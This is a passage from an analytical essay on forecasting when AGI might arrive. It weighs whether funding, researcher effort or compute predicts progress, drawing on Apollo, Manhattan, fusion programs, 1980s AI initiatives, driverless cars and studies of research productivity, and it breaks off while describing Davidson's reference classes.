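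Artemis, NASA's current effort to return people to the Moon, has a similar goal to Apollo's, but its funding has been much lower and flatter, averaging about $6 billion a year since 2017. Apollo's funding peaked at about $42 billion a year in inflation-adjusted dollars. Dreier expects Artemis to have cost about $105 billion by its first landing, which NASA plans for 2028, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo.

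If NASA keeps to that date, Artemis will have taken about eleven years, compared with about eight for Apollo. On these figures alone, spending nearly three times as much saved Apollo three years. The real saving was probably larger, because Artemis started with commercial rockets and facilities that Apollo lacked, and with everything NASA learned from Apollo. Dreier thinks the early surge in funding was especially valuable because it let NASA work on the whole range of engineering problems.

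These comparisons don't show that fast-growing budgets generally cause success. NASA had studied a crewed landing in 1959 and 1960, so when Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether the United States could beat the Soviets to the Moon, the agency could tell him it had a chance. The budget grew after experts had judged the goal achievable, so the money may not explain all of the success. Funding for Stine's third case, federal energy research, also rose rapidly, but its results were generally seen as weaker.

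There is decent evidence that extra money shortens a program when experts can list the remaining tasks and work on them in parallel. The evidence is much weaker for AGI, where nobody has a complete list of those tasks.

### The comparison in dollars

Growth rates don't show how much each program spent in total. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) compares nearly $1.6 trillion in AI investment since 2013 with about $36 billion for Manhattan and $250–300 billion for Apollo, adjusted for inflation. It cites Reuters and Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field.

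The historical figures are sound. Dreier puts total spending on Apollo at $25.8 billion in the dollars of the time, or $264 billion in 2019 dollars. His later spreadsheet gives $298 billion in 2024 dollars, and The Planetary Society gives $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Manhattan's $2.2 billion is harder to convert because the result depends on which prices or wages the analyst uses. Stine gives $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Wellerstein, who counts only spending to the end of 1945 and adjusts for labour costs, gives $30 billion in 2012 dollars. TechRadar's $36 billion is a plausible update.

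The AI figure is less certain. Investment in AI companies pays for sales, customer service and acquisitions as well as research, and much of the research isn't aimed at AGI. TechRadar also cites a forecast of $2.5 trillion of AI spending in 2026. That is more than TechRadar's own total for all years since 2013, so the two numbers almost certainly measure different things.

Adjusting for inflation also makes the old programs look small, because the economy has grown much faster than prices. Dreier calculates that a program with Apollo's share of GDP would have cost $655 billion in 2020. In today's larger economy it would cost over $900 billion. Manhattan's budget peaked at 0.4% of GDP in 1944, and the whole program cost 2.3 times that year's budget, so a program of the same relative size would now cost roughly $285 billion.

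| | Dollars of the time | Adjusted for inflation | Same share of today's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | $2.2 billion | about $36 billion | about $285 billion |
| Apollo | $25.8 billion | $309 billion | over $900 billion |
| AI investment since 2013 | | nearly $1.6 trillion | |

Investors have put the equivalent of about five Apollo programs into AI after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than two when measured as a share of GDP. Current annual spending is high by either measure. TechRadar reports an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will together spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is around 2% of US GDP, five times the peak share spent on Manhattan or Apollo, although the companies build some of their data centres abroad and use many of them to serve customers. Martin and Halina's claim that no AI project has funding on Manhattan's scale was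 reasonable when they made it but is now out of date.

These totals can support either optimism or scepticism. An optimist can point out that AI has far more money than two programs that succeeded. A sceptic can argue that because AI spending has already reached several times Apollo's cost without producing AGI, a dollar must buy much less progress toward AGI than it bought toward the Moon.

Successes per dollar give a crude measure of the sceptic's point. Manhattan and Apollo both succeeded, at a combined cost of about $326 billion in today's money (counting Apollo's spending only up to the first landing), or one success per $163 billion. If AI had the same constant chance of success per dollar, the probability of spending $1.6 trillion without success would be less than 1 in 10,000. If all three spending totals were instead measured as shares of GDP, the probability would be about 7%.

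Since AGI hasn't arrived, at least one assumption behind the calculation is wrong. The rate is certainly too high, because it comes from two programs that people remember for succeeding. The $1.6 trillion also overstates the effort toward AGI. If only a tenth of it paid for relevant research, the probability of no success so far would be about 37%, so the failure would be unsurprising. Counting dollars instead of years therefore doesn't by itself make the programs comparable. The forecaster still has to decide which spending to include and whether a dollar buys as much progress on one problem as on another.

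### A training run on the same scale

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, estimated how much compute a US government program would have if it pooled private companies' AI resources and spent as much of GDP as Manhattan or Apollo did at its peak. They put Manhattan's peak at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo's at 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

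But the 0.8% figure covers all of NASA. Van Nimmen and colleagues say Apollo never made up more than 60% of NASA's effort, so Stine's 0.4% is a closer estimate for Apollo alone.

Berg and Ho assume that the program spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware whose performance per dollar improves by 30% a year. If all the chips then train one model for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, they perform about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. A budget of $122 billion a year would halve this to about 6 × 10^28. A second method, which extrapolates the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, gives about 3 × 10^29.

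Berg and Ho's main estimate is a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about two years earlier than the existing trend would reach that size. The run would use about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest model they knew of in July 2025. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, and Berg and Ho think that gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply it.

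Much of the gain would come from pooling resources rather than from extra money. They extrapolated that US buyers were already on course to spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware. Combining existing resources in one project would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, enough to bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips. They also say that developers usually work up to a much larger training run through experiments and trial runs, which take time. They suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

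## Stalled programs: too little effort, or too little return?

Nuclear fusion releases energy by merging light atomic nuclei. The US government began funding fusion power research in 1951, and 75 years later nobody has built a fusion power plant. That record is very discouraging as a calendar rate, but it might not be as an effort-based rate if governments never paid for the work that a power plant requires.

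The same question arises for two government AI programs of the 1980s and for driverless cars. All three missed their goals or deadlines, but their funding differed greatly.

### Fusion with a price instead of a date

In its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration estimated how the arrival of fusion power would depend on its budget. The agency described five levels of funding, called Logics. Logic I was steady basic research, and the agency warned that this pace might never lead to a practical power system. Each of the other four ended in a demonstration reactor, a plant that would prove the technology ready for commercial use.

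| Funding level | First demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Logic II, moderately expanding | about 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III, aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV, accelerated | about 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V, maximum effective effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The total cost hardly changes between Logic II and Logic IV. The planners assumed that a reactor needed about $15 billion of work, and that the country could have it in 1993 or in 2005 depending on how quickly it spent the money. This is a strong form of the premise that success depends on effort rather than time. Yet even these planners expected extreme haste to be expensive, since Logic V would have moved the date from 1993 to 1990 and added 36% to the total.

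*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history written for Congress, reports a similar pair of estimates from 1979. The Department of Energy estimated that a demonstration plant would cost, in 1981 dollars, $12.1 billion if it opened in 1995 and $11.9 billion if it opened in 2000.

The 1976 dates also depended on experimental results. With Logic III funding, good early results would have allowed a reactor in 1995, and disappointing ones would have delayed it to 2005. These dates were for the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that confines hot fuel with magnetic fields. If another design proved better, the planners expected its first reactor in 2004 or 2007.

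### What the US paid

Congress never funded Logic III. The table compares its planned budgets with actual appropriations, which come from Rowberg's list and use his adjustment for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Logic III, millions of 1978 dollars | Actual, millions of 1978 dollars | Actual as share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 410 | 325 | 79% |
| 1982 | 755 | 322 | 43% |
| 1986 | 794 | 231 | 29% |
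| 1990 | 746 | 173 | 23% |
| 1995 | 1,041 | 168 | 16% |
| 1998 | 654 | 99 | 15% |

Logic III called for $15.5 billion over the 21 years to 1998, and Congress provided about $4.5 billion, or 29%. The budget stayed near its 1977 peak until 1984 and then fell by two-thirds. Providing the rest would have taken another 105 years at the fiscal 2000 funding level.

Congress had briefly seemed willing to pay. In 1980 it passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which set 2000 as the date for a demonstration reactor. Dean, who had chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, recalls it as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004). President Carter signed the act three months before leaving office, as the energy crisis was ending, and nobody carried out its provisions. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, which Congress had approved in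 the mid-1970s, was the last major US machine on the planned path to a power plant.

The pattern repeated in the 1990s. According to the American Institute of Physics, a 1995 review panel thought a demonstration reactor by about 2025 was reasonable if the money was available, but saw a "strong probability" that the money would not come. Congress cut the budget by about a third the next year.

Advocates of fusion argue that it has lacked money rather than time. Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, argues that fusion funding was at a "sub-critical level" for much of that period. In Slashdot's *MIT Fusion Researchers Answer Your Questions*, from 2012, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) suggested thinking of a working fusion plant as about $80 billion of worldwide funding away, rather than some number of years. They had a stake in the argument because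 the government was proposing to close their tokamak, but the budget figures support them.

Lack of money is enough to explain why there was no reactor in 1998, since the planners received less than a third of what they had said they needed. If a forecaster counts 1976 to 1998 as 22 failed trials, most of those trials are years when nobody was building the machines the plan required.

The shortfall is smaller if the forecaster counts doublings of cumulative effort. By the end of fiscal 1977, the US had spent about $4.3 billion on magnetic fusion, in 2000 dollars. Logic III would have raised that total almost tenfold by 1998, which is 3.3 doublings. The actual budgets raised it 3.6-fold, or 1.8 doublings. If each doubling had a 20% chance of success, the full plan would have had a 52% chance of producing a reactor by 1998, and the actual program 34%. On that assumption, the program's failure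 is still some evidence that fusion is harder than the forecaster thought, but it is almost no evidence if a reactor has a fixed price, as the planners assumed.

### Would full funding have been enough?

Fusion's target dates were already slipping while its budget was growing. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the program, hoped to show that fusion was scientifically feasible within 10 or 11 years. By 1971 it was giving 1980 as a possible date. In 1974 it moved the target for a demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s, during a four-year period when the budget grew about 1.5-fold a year after inflation.

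The funded parts of the program also fell somewhat short. Physicists measure a fusion experiment by Q, the fusion power it produces divided by the power used to heat the fuel. Breakeven is a Q of 1, and Rowberg says an operating reactor will need more than 10. Congress expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor to demonstrate breakeven, but when Rowberg wrote, the best Q any large tokamak had reached with reactor fuel was about 0.6.

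That was still enormous progress, because the fusion power from tokamaks had risen nearly a trillionfold in 30 years. But Rowberg expected the remaining engineering, such as turning the energy into electricity and removing waste from the fuel, to be about as hard as the physics. An important technical measure can therefore improve this much while the goal remains decades away.

A better test of the funding argument is the National Ignition Facility, a multibillion-dollar laser that the US built with defence money. Dean wrote in 2004 that it would try to ignite a pellet of fuel around 2010. The laser was finished in time, but it didn't get more energy out of a pellet than it put in until December 2022. By this measure, it is still the only machine to have achieved net fusion energy, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). Lack of money doesn't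 seem to be the main reason it succeeded about twelve years later than its builders had hoped.

ITER, a large international tokamak, is a more ambiguous case. Dean says its partners couldn't move from design to construction in the 1990s, mostly for financial reasons. Since then, it has had substantial funding. Fusion for Energy's *Investment in fusion private sector initiatives reaches 13 billion EUR* puts the European Union's spending at €6.8 billion for its 45% share. In 2012, the MIT researchers expected construction to finish by about 2022, but it is still under way.

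If money is the right measure of the distance to fusion, the remaining cost should fall as governments spend. The 1976 figure of $15.5 billion is roughly $50 billion in 2012 dollars, and the MIT estimate in 2012 was $80 billion. The first figure was for a US program and the second for the whole world, but there is no sign that decades of spending had reduced the remaining cost. The expected time under generous funding hadn't fallen either. The 1980 act allowed 20 years for a demonstration reactor, and in 2012 the MIT researchers thought a crash program would need about 20.

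This suggests that the original cost estimate was too low. Congress's auditor warned at the time that nobody knew when fusion might become commercially viable (GAO, 1979).

The money may also have gone to the wrong design. Issues in Science and Technology's *Fusion Research with a Future* urged the US program to abandon its "dead-end focus" and explore other routes to practical power. According to Dean, program managers in the 1980s protected the tokamak by cutting other magnetic designs, although many scientists doubted that such a complex machine could produce affordable electricity. A larger budget might just have bought larger tokamaks, but it might also have preserved the other designs, since the managers narrowed the program because money was short.

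On balance, the US magnetic program was severely underfunded, and the funding it did get produced somewhat less progress than its planners expected. Full funding would probably have brought a reactor closer, but there is little reason to think it would have delivered one in 1998.

### Private fusion since 2020

Private investors are now funding the experiment that Congress declined to pay for, although with different designs. Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026 and $14.24 billion over six years, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). After inflation, the six-year total is about half of what the US government spent on magnetic fusion from 1951 to 2000, and perhaps a fifth of the cost of Logic III.

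The growth is fast but uneven. According to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* (2025), the companies raised $2.64 billion in the year to July 2025, 178% more than the year before. Fundraising has grown about 2.2-fold a year for two years, the same pace as Apollo's early budgets, after falling from a peak in 2022.

So far the money has paid for construction. The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* (2026) reports that none had reached breakeven by June 2026. The best funded is Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which has raised $4 billion and is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. The company originally hoped to show net energy in 2025, but Zawya's *Fusion could anchor future clean energy mix, says CFS CEO* gives 2027, with a power plant to follow in the early 2030s. In July 2026, SPARC was about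 80% complete, and the chief executive had no update on when it would be finished, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* (2026).

It is too early to judge private fusion. SPARC, which has not yet been switched on, should give the first good evidence on whether faster spending has made up for some of the lost decades. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that about 70% of the companies still expect a fusion plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s.

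### Two AI programs with planned budgets

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was much closer to a fixed-effort program. It began in 1982 with a ten-year schedule. Its planners wanted computers that could reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language, and they tried to achieve this with machines that carried out many logical inferences at once.

The government spent roughly ¥54 billion (about $400 million) over the decade, less than some early announcements had suggested. After a build-up of about two years, the budget stayed near ¥5–7 billion a year until the project wound down. The researchers finished on schedule in 1992 with working parallel computers and a programming language for them, but the machines could not converse or reason as the planners had hoped. By then, ordinary commercial computers were so fast that few customers wanted specialised ones.

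The US responded to the Japanese project with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched in 1983. DARPA planned to spend about $600 million in the first five years of a ten-year program and had spent about $1 billion by 1993. It wanted a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

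The research contributed to parallel computing and speech recognition. But DARPA cut back the AI work in the late 1980s, and the program never achieved the broad machine intelligence its founders had described. The vehicle could follow a road slowly in good conditions when DARPA ended work on it.

Both programs got a poor return on their money. They received most or all of the funding they needed to carry out their plans, but the plans did not work. Doubling either budget would probably have produced more parallel computers and more rules for them to run, without making the computers much more intelligent.

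Measured in compute, though, these programs look tiny. A leading supercomputer of 1990 performed on the order of 10 billion operations per second, so running it non-stop for a year would have given about 3 × 10^17 operations. The estimates by Berg and Ho imply that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25, or some 60 million times as many. No budget of the 1980s could have bought that much compute. A forecaster who measures effort in dollars will therefore treat these programs as significant evidence that AI is hard, while one who measures it in compute will treat them as very weak evidence.

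### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a closer match for AI's recent growth, since private companies competed to develop them and investment rose quickly. Google started its project, now called Waymo, in 2009. Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. In the boom that followed, General Motors planned a driverless taxi service for 2019, Ford planned one for 2021, and Tesla's Elon Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020. By 2022 companies and investors had put roughly $100 billion into the field.

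None of those dates was met. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Argo AI, which Ford had backed, closed in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in 2024, after it had spent more than $10 billion and one of the cars had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

Waymo kept going, and by 2026 it was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several US cities. Baidu and other companies run large services in China. This is a commercial success, though still a small one. Uber handles more than 200 million trips a week worldwide, so Waymo provides well under 1% as many.

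Self-driving cars succeeded, but later than the amount of investment alone would have suggested. The first limited service arrived about three years after Brin's date, and a service at meaningful scale took several more years. Some of the delay was hard to shorten with more money. Dangerous situations on the road are rare, so a company has to drive many miles to find them, and it can't safely deploy thousands of cars until it has handled enough of these situations. Regulators and passengers also want to see a safety record in one city before they accept the cars in the next.

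The amount of money spent doesn't explain which companies succeeded. General Motors and Waymo both spent billions of dollars developing robotaxis during the same period, but only Waymo still runs a robotaxi service.

| Program | Plan | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US magnetic fusion, 1978–98 | $15.5 billion in 1978 dollars, with a reactor in 1998 | $4.5 billion and no reactor | Starved of inputs, with returns below expectations |
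| Private fusion | No common plan, with SPARC's net energy first due in 2025 | $14.2 billion raised by July 2026, no breakeven yet | Too early to judge |
| Fifth Generation | Ten years of government funding, to 1992 | About ¥54 billion, finished on time without its main goals | Poor return on money |
| Strategic Computing | About $600 million in the first five years of ten | About $1 billion by 1993, with useful by-products | Poor return on money |
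| Driverless cars | No common budget, with services due in 2017–2021 | About $100 billion by 2022, limited service from 2020 and a larger one by 2026 | Success later than money alone predicted |

Counting effort in money removes much of the apparent delay for US magnetic fusion and little of it for the others.

### What a growing budget tells a forecaster

Budgets often rise because research is going well. In the late 1960s, Soviet scientists announced that the tokamak held its fuel far better than earlier machines. A few years later, US officials told Congress that they might prove fusion feasible by 1980, and Congress gave them more than they had requested. The oil crisis then pushed the budget up for reasons unrelated to physics, but the early increases followed good results.

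Private investment has followed a similar pattern. In *Funding the fusion revolution*, Hennick says the billions going into fusion reflect increased hopes. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) says visible progress on SPARC attracted its latest investors, although a company announcing a funding round has an incentive to say so. One US government program ties funding directly to progress by paying fusion companies only when they reach agreed technical targets. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in 2024, after its paid rides passed 100,000 a week.

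Rowberg thinks Congress became less willing to fund fusion once it realised that a commercial plant was still several decades off. If so, slow progress caused some of the shortage of money, which weakens the claim that the shortage caused the delay.

Comparing programs with growing budgets to the rest can be misleading if funders favor promising programs. Suppose there are 100 programs. Twenty look promising and have a 50% chance of success, while the other 80 have a 5% chance. Funders triple the budgets of 16 promising programs and 8 unpromising ones, but the extra money has no effect. About 35% of the programs with growing budgets will succeed, compared with about 7% of the rest. A forecaster who looked only at these success rates would conclude that budget growth makes success nearly five times as likely.

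If investors in AI are as good at spotting promising research as the funders in this example, their money is a favourable sign whether growth causes success or only accompanies it. But the argument that a year of heavy AI spending produces more progress than a year of light spending holds only if growth helps cause success. Investors may also be right about AI's current products and still judge the prospects of AGI poorly.

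The other difficulty is that budgets also rise because of hopes that turn out to be wrong. US spending on magnetic fusion grew more than elevenfold between fiscal 1954 and 1958, after inflation, and nearly sixfold between 1973 and 1977. Neither surge led to a power plant. A forecaster who knew only about the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program would have expected both surges to succeed.

The more common rapid budget growth was among programs that stalled, the less it should therefore raise a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a program a 10% chance of success and then learns that its budget has been growing quickly. If 80% of successful programs and 20% of stalled ones had grown that quickly, the chance rises to 31%. If 60% of stalled programs had, it rises only to 13%. The forecaster can't determine from a handful of famous programs whether 20% or 60% is closer to the true share.

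## What studies of research effort show about returns

Research fields offer better evidence of how much progress extra effort usually produces than a handful of famous programs can, because companies and governments have recorded their R&D spending for decades. Some fields also have good records of results, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the bushels of corn harvested per acre.

These records, like the figures for solar panels, cover technologies that already worked, but they show how quickly effort grows in a productive field and how much progress came with that growth.

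### Eighteen times the researchers for the same doubling

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the effective number of researchers. It estimates that number by dividing R&D spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. If a chipmaker spends $1 billion on R&D and such workers earn $100,000, it has 10,000 effective researchers, even if some of the money pays for equipment.

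"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its main example. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18.

| Field | Growth of research effort | Growth per year | Fall in research productivity |
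|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 4.3% | 41-fold |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 6.8% | 18-fold |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | 5- to 23-fold | 4.2–7.8% | 12- to 52-fold |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | 9-fold | about 5% | 5-fold |

The measure of progress differs between rows. For the whole economy it is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. For corn it is growth in yield per acre, and the range depends on whether research into protecting crops from pests and weeds counts as effort. For drugs it is the number of new compounds approved each year.

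Medical research shows a similar decline when returns are measured in years of life saved instead of drugs. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one year.

Shulman told Patel that computing became about a million times cheaper over roughly the period in which chip research grew 18-fold. That is four or five doublings of computing performance for each doubling of researchers. He objects to treating the 18-fold rise as a sign that progress will soon end. He argues that if AI systems could do the research, a million times the compute would supply far more labour than an 18-fold increase in research would need.

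### Jones's equation

Davidson derives his percentage-based trials from Ȧ = δ·L·A^φ, where A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. This is a version of an equation Jones proposed in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of progress, δ·L/A^(1−φ). If φ is 1, A drops out, and a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. Several growth models of the early 1990s assumed that φ is 1, so they predicted that doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. But the number of scientists and engineers doing R&D in the United States rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, and economic growth didn't speed up, so Jones concluded that φ must be below 1.

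If φ is 0.5, then when the technology is four times as good as it was at the start, the same researchers improve it at half the original percentage rate, so the field needs twice as many of them to keep the original pace. In general, each doubling of the technology requires 1 − φ doublings of the workforce to keep the percentage rate of improvement steady. In the long run, the rate of progress is the growth rate of the workforce divided by 1 − φ.

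For chips, 6.8% divided by 35% gives 1 − φ of about 0.2, so φ is about 0.8. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate that 1 − φ is about 3.1. A doubling of research effort therefore comes with about five doublings of chip density, but only about a third of a doubling, or a 25% improvement, in the economy's productivity.

A φ of 0.8 is compatible with researchers benefiting a great deal from earlier discoveries. Each chip researcher now adds far more transistors to a chip than a researcher did in 1971, but this gain has not kept up with the growth in the number of transistors needed for a 35% improvement.

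The equation also gives an estimate for a fixed-effort program. If the chip research workforce had stayed at its 1971 size, density growth would have slowed from 35% a year to about 9% by 2014, and chips would have become roughly 1,000 times denser over the period instead of about 3 million times.

### Tripling the workforce doesn't triple the work

That estimate assumes that 18 people get 18 times as much done as one. In practice, teams working at the same time often try the same idea, race to the same result, or repeat a colleague's failed work because the failure was never published. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and represent it by replacing L in the equation with L^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1.

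Tripling the workforce triples the rate of discovery if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only √3, or about 1.7, if λ is 0.5. With λ at 0.5, a workforce that triples every year for four years becomes 81 times as large but makes discoveries only nine times as fast.

This lowers the forecast for the hypothetical program that tripled its effort every year for four years. With λ at 0.5, its 120 units accomplish as much as about 19 units spent at the old pace. Its chance of success falls from 91% to 32% at a 2% chance per unit, and from 47% to 19% at a 20% chance per doubling. Both lower figures are still well above the 8% that a calendar rate gives, but the gap is much smaller. If the program had spread the 120 units over 120 years, one a year, it would have lost nothing to duplication.

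Crowding could also explain part of the fall in research productivity in the chip figures. If λ is 0.5, a workforce 18 times as large did about 4.2 times as much useful work. Duplication then accounts for a 4.2-fold fall, and the greater difficulty of the remaining problems accounts for another 4.2-fold.

The record of a field that grows smoothly gives almost no information about which explanation is right. It reveals the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which is about 5 for chips, but a λ of 1 with a φ of 0.8 fits that history as well as a λ of 0.5 with a φ of 0.9. The two pairs give different predictions when staffing changes abruptly. If the workforce had been frozen in 1971, chips would have become about 1,000 times denser by 2014 under the first pair and about 10,000 times denser under the second. If staff suddenly tripled, progress would at first speed up 3-fold under the first pair and 1.7-fold under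 the second.

The same problem arises with aircraft that all fly 3,000 hours a year. Estimating λ requires fields where effort rose or fell sharply, and good data on such fields are rare. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey economists' methods in *Estimating Idea Production* and warn that estimation in practice is "riddled with difficulties".

### Did the extra effort cause the progress?

In Jones's equation, effort causes progress, but in the chip industry some of the causation ran the other way. For years, companies agreed on roadmaps for how small transistors should become and by when, then spent whatever it took to keep to them. If progress had been easier, they would probably have spent less. So the 18-fold rise may be a fair measure of the effort the doublings required, but we can't infer from it how much faster chips would have improved with a 36-fold rise.

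Medical funding provides cleaner evidence that money helps cause results rather than only following them. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health, whose funding rules sometimes gave one disease more money than another for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was. An extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 additional patents by private companies. But the study counted patents, not cures, and it concerns modest additions to large existing fields, which are a poor guide to the effects of budgets that triple every year.

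### Effort grows in the reference class too

These studies weaken the claim that AI's growth makes it incomparable with past research. Effort in every field in the table grew by about 4% to 8% a year for at least four decades, so a rate per calendar year taken from these fields needs correcting only for how much faster AI effort is growing.

Suppose a reference class of research fields had a 2.5% chance of success per year while its effort grew at the US average of 4.3%. Davidson assumes that the number of AI researchers will grow 11% a year until 2036, and then at that average, rounded to 4%. On the per-doubling assumption, a field whose effort grew 11% a year would have a yearly chance of about 6%. That correction is substantial, but it is smaller than the uncertainty of a forecaster who is unsure whether the base rate should be 1% or 5%.

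Replacing the 11% with the threefold annual growth of AI's compute would raise the yearly chance to almost 50%. But this compares growth in AI's compute with growth in other fields' researchers, and those fields have had growing compute too. Drug designers or weather forecasters with a flat computing budget would have gained about 35% more compute a year, continuously compounded, if the computing power they could buy had kept pace with chip density. AI's compute has been growing about three times as fast, which would make the yearly chance about 8%. Neither comparison is quite right, because compute matters more to AI than it did to most of the older fields. The estimate depends heavily on how much weight each input is given.

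Duplication of effort affects this comparison less than it affected the hypothetical program. If the reference class and AI have both been growing steadily for a long time, and λ is the same for both, duplication slows them by the same proportion, so the base rate already reflects the slowdown. Duplication matters more when a field suddenly shifts from slow to fast growth, because its recent effort involves more duplication than its early effort did.

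The table also gives a reason to doubt that growth in effort alone predicts the speed of progress well. On the narrower definition of effort, corn research grew 7.8% a year and chip research 6.8%, but corn yields rose about 2% a year and chip density 35%. A forecast based on growth in effort alone would have put corn slightly ahead. The two fields differed far more in their returns to effort than in how fast their effort grew.

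### Disputes over the measurements

The comparison between corn and chips depends on how output is measured. Chip density is proportional to one over the square of a transistor's width, so five doublings of density are only two and a half halvings of width. Measuring progress by width would therefore give half the return per doubling of effort from the same research. No choice of measure makes the returns for chips similar to those for corn, but the value of φ depends on the measure as well as the field.

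Most criticism has focused on total factor productivity, the measure behind the 41-fold fall for the US economy. It is the growth left after accounting for labour and capital, so it includes the effects of regulation, trade, recessions and errors in the price data, and many valuable inventions barely affect it. These problems are a good reason to put little weight on the 41-fold figure, but they don't affect the figures for chips, corn or drugs. Those figures have other weaknesses. For example, a cure and a minor variation on an existing pill each add one to a count of new drugs.

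Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on an earlier version of the paper, questions the benchmark of constant percentage growth. That benchmark is demanding because each year's improvement has to be larger than the last. The average chip researcher in 2014 was over 100,000 times as productive as the average one in 1971 if productivity is measured by the number of transistors added to a given area. In corn, research productivity has fallen on either benchmark, since yields have risen by roughly the same number of bushels each year while research effort multiplied. For AGI, the right benchmark is one where equal improvements bring it equally closer, and nobody knows which one that is.

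The finding seems to hold outside the United States too. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* by Böing and Hünermund, cited in *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), found similar declines among companies in China and Germany.

The more recent *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation for the decline. It links US companies to their patents over 46 years, which separates two steps that the economy-wide figure combines, from research to patents and from patents to growth. Patents per researcher had risen, and the relationship between a company's patents and its growth was fairly stable, but growth unrelated to patenting had declined. If these findings are right, the fall in research productivity across the economy partly reflects problems outside research, and returns to effort are better than the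 41-fold figure suggests. However, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because companies also file them for legal and strategic reasons. We can also learn little from the study about chips or crops, where the measures of progress are physical.

Another objection is that researchers can move to a new technology instead of improving the old one. Research on steam engines ran into diminishing returns, but by then engineers had moved on to electric motors and internal combustion. Measurements within one product line miss such replacements. Bloom and colleagues tried to capture them by studying whole companies, which can drop old products and develop new ones, and found that research productivity had fallen at most companies too. But studying companies still misses much of the progress that comes from new companies, which often introduce the replacement.

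AI has already gone through at least one such change. In the 1980s, the Strategic Computing Initiative put much of its effort into programs built from hand-written rules, and the returns were poor. Most recent progress has come from neural networks, which learn from data. A forecaster in 1988 who extrapolated from the returns to rule-based AI would have badly underestimated today's systems. Measurements of the returns to today's methods could also be misleading if AGI requires another change of approach, because how soon researchers find a new approach may depend little on how fast they are improving the current one.

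## Davidson's estimates in years, researcher-years and compute

Effort grows in most research fields, so correcting a calendar rate for AI's growth means comparing AI's growth rate with theirs. Davidson does this in his 2021 report, the most detailed attempt to turn a chance per year into a chance per unit of input. He estimates the chance that someone builds AGI by the end of 2036, given that nobody had by the end of 2020. His definition of AGI also requires that the AI cost no more than a human doing the same work.

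Davidson deliberately leaves out how AI systems work and what they can already do. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much time, labour and compute went into AI each year, and that nobody has built AGI.

### From reference classes to 4%

Davidson replaces the 50% that Laplace's rule gives the first year with a much lower *first-trial probability*, the chance that the first trial succeeds. If this is 1/300, the next trial's chance of success falls to 1/301 after one failure, 1/302 after two, and so on. After n failures, the chance of success within the next m trials is m/(299 + n + m).

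He arrives at 1/300 by comparing four reference classes:

- Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He considers this the most relevant class and lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Such a list favours successes, so his cautious estimate is a 25% chance within 100 years, which corresponds to 1/300. His optimistic estimate, 50% within 50 years, corresponds to 1/50.
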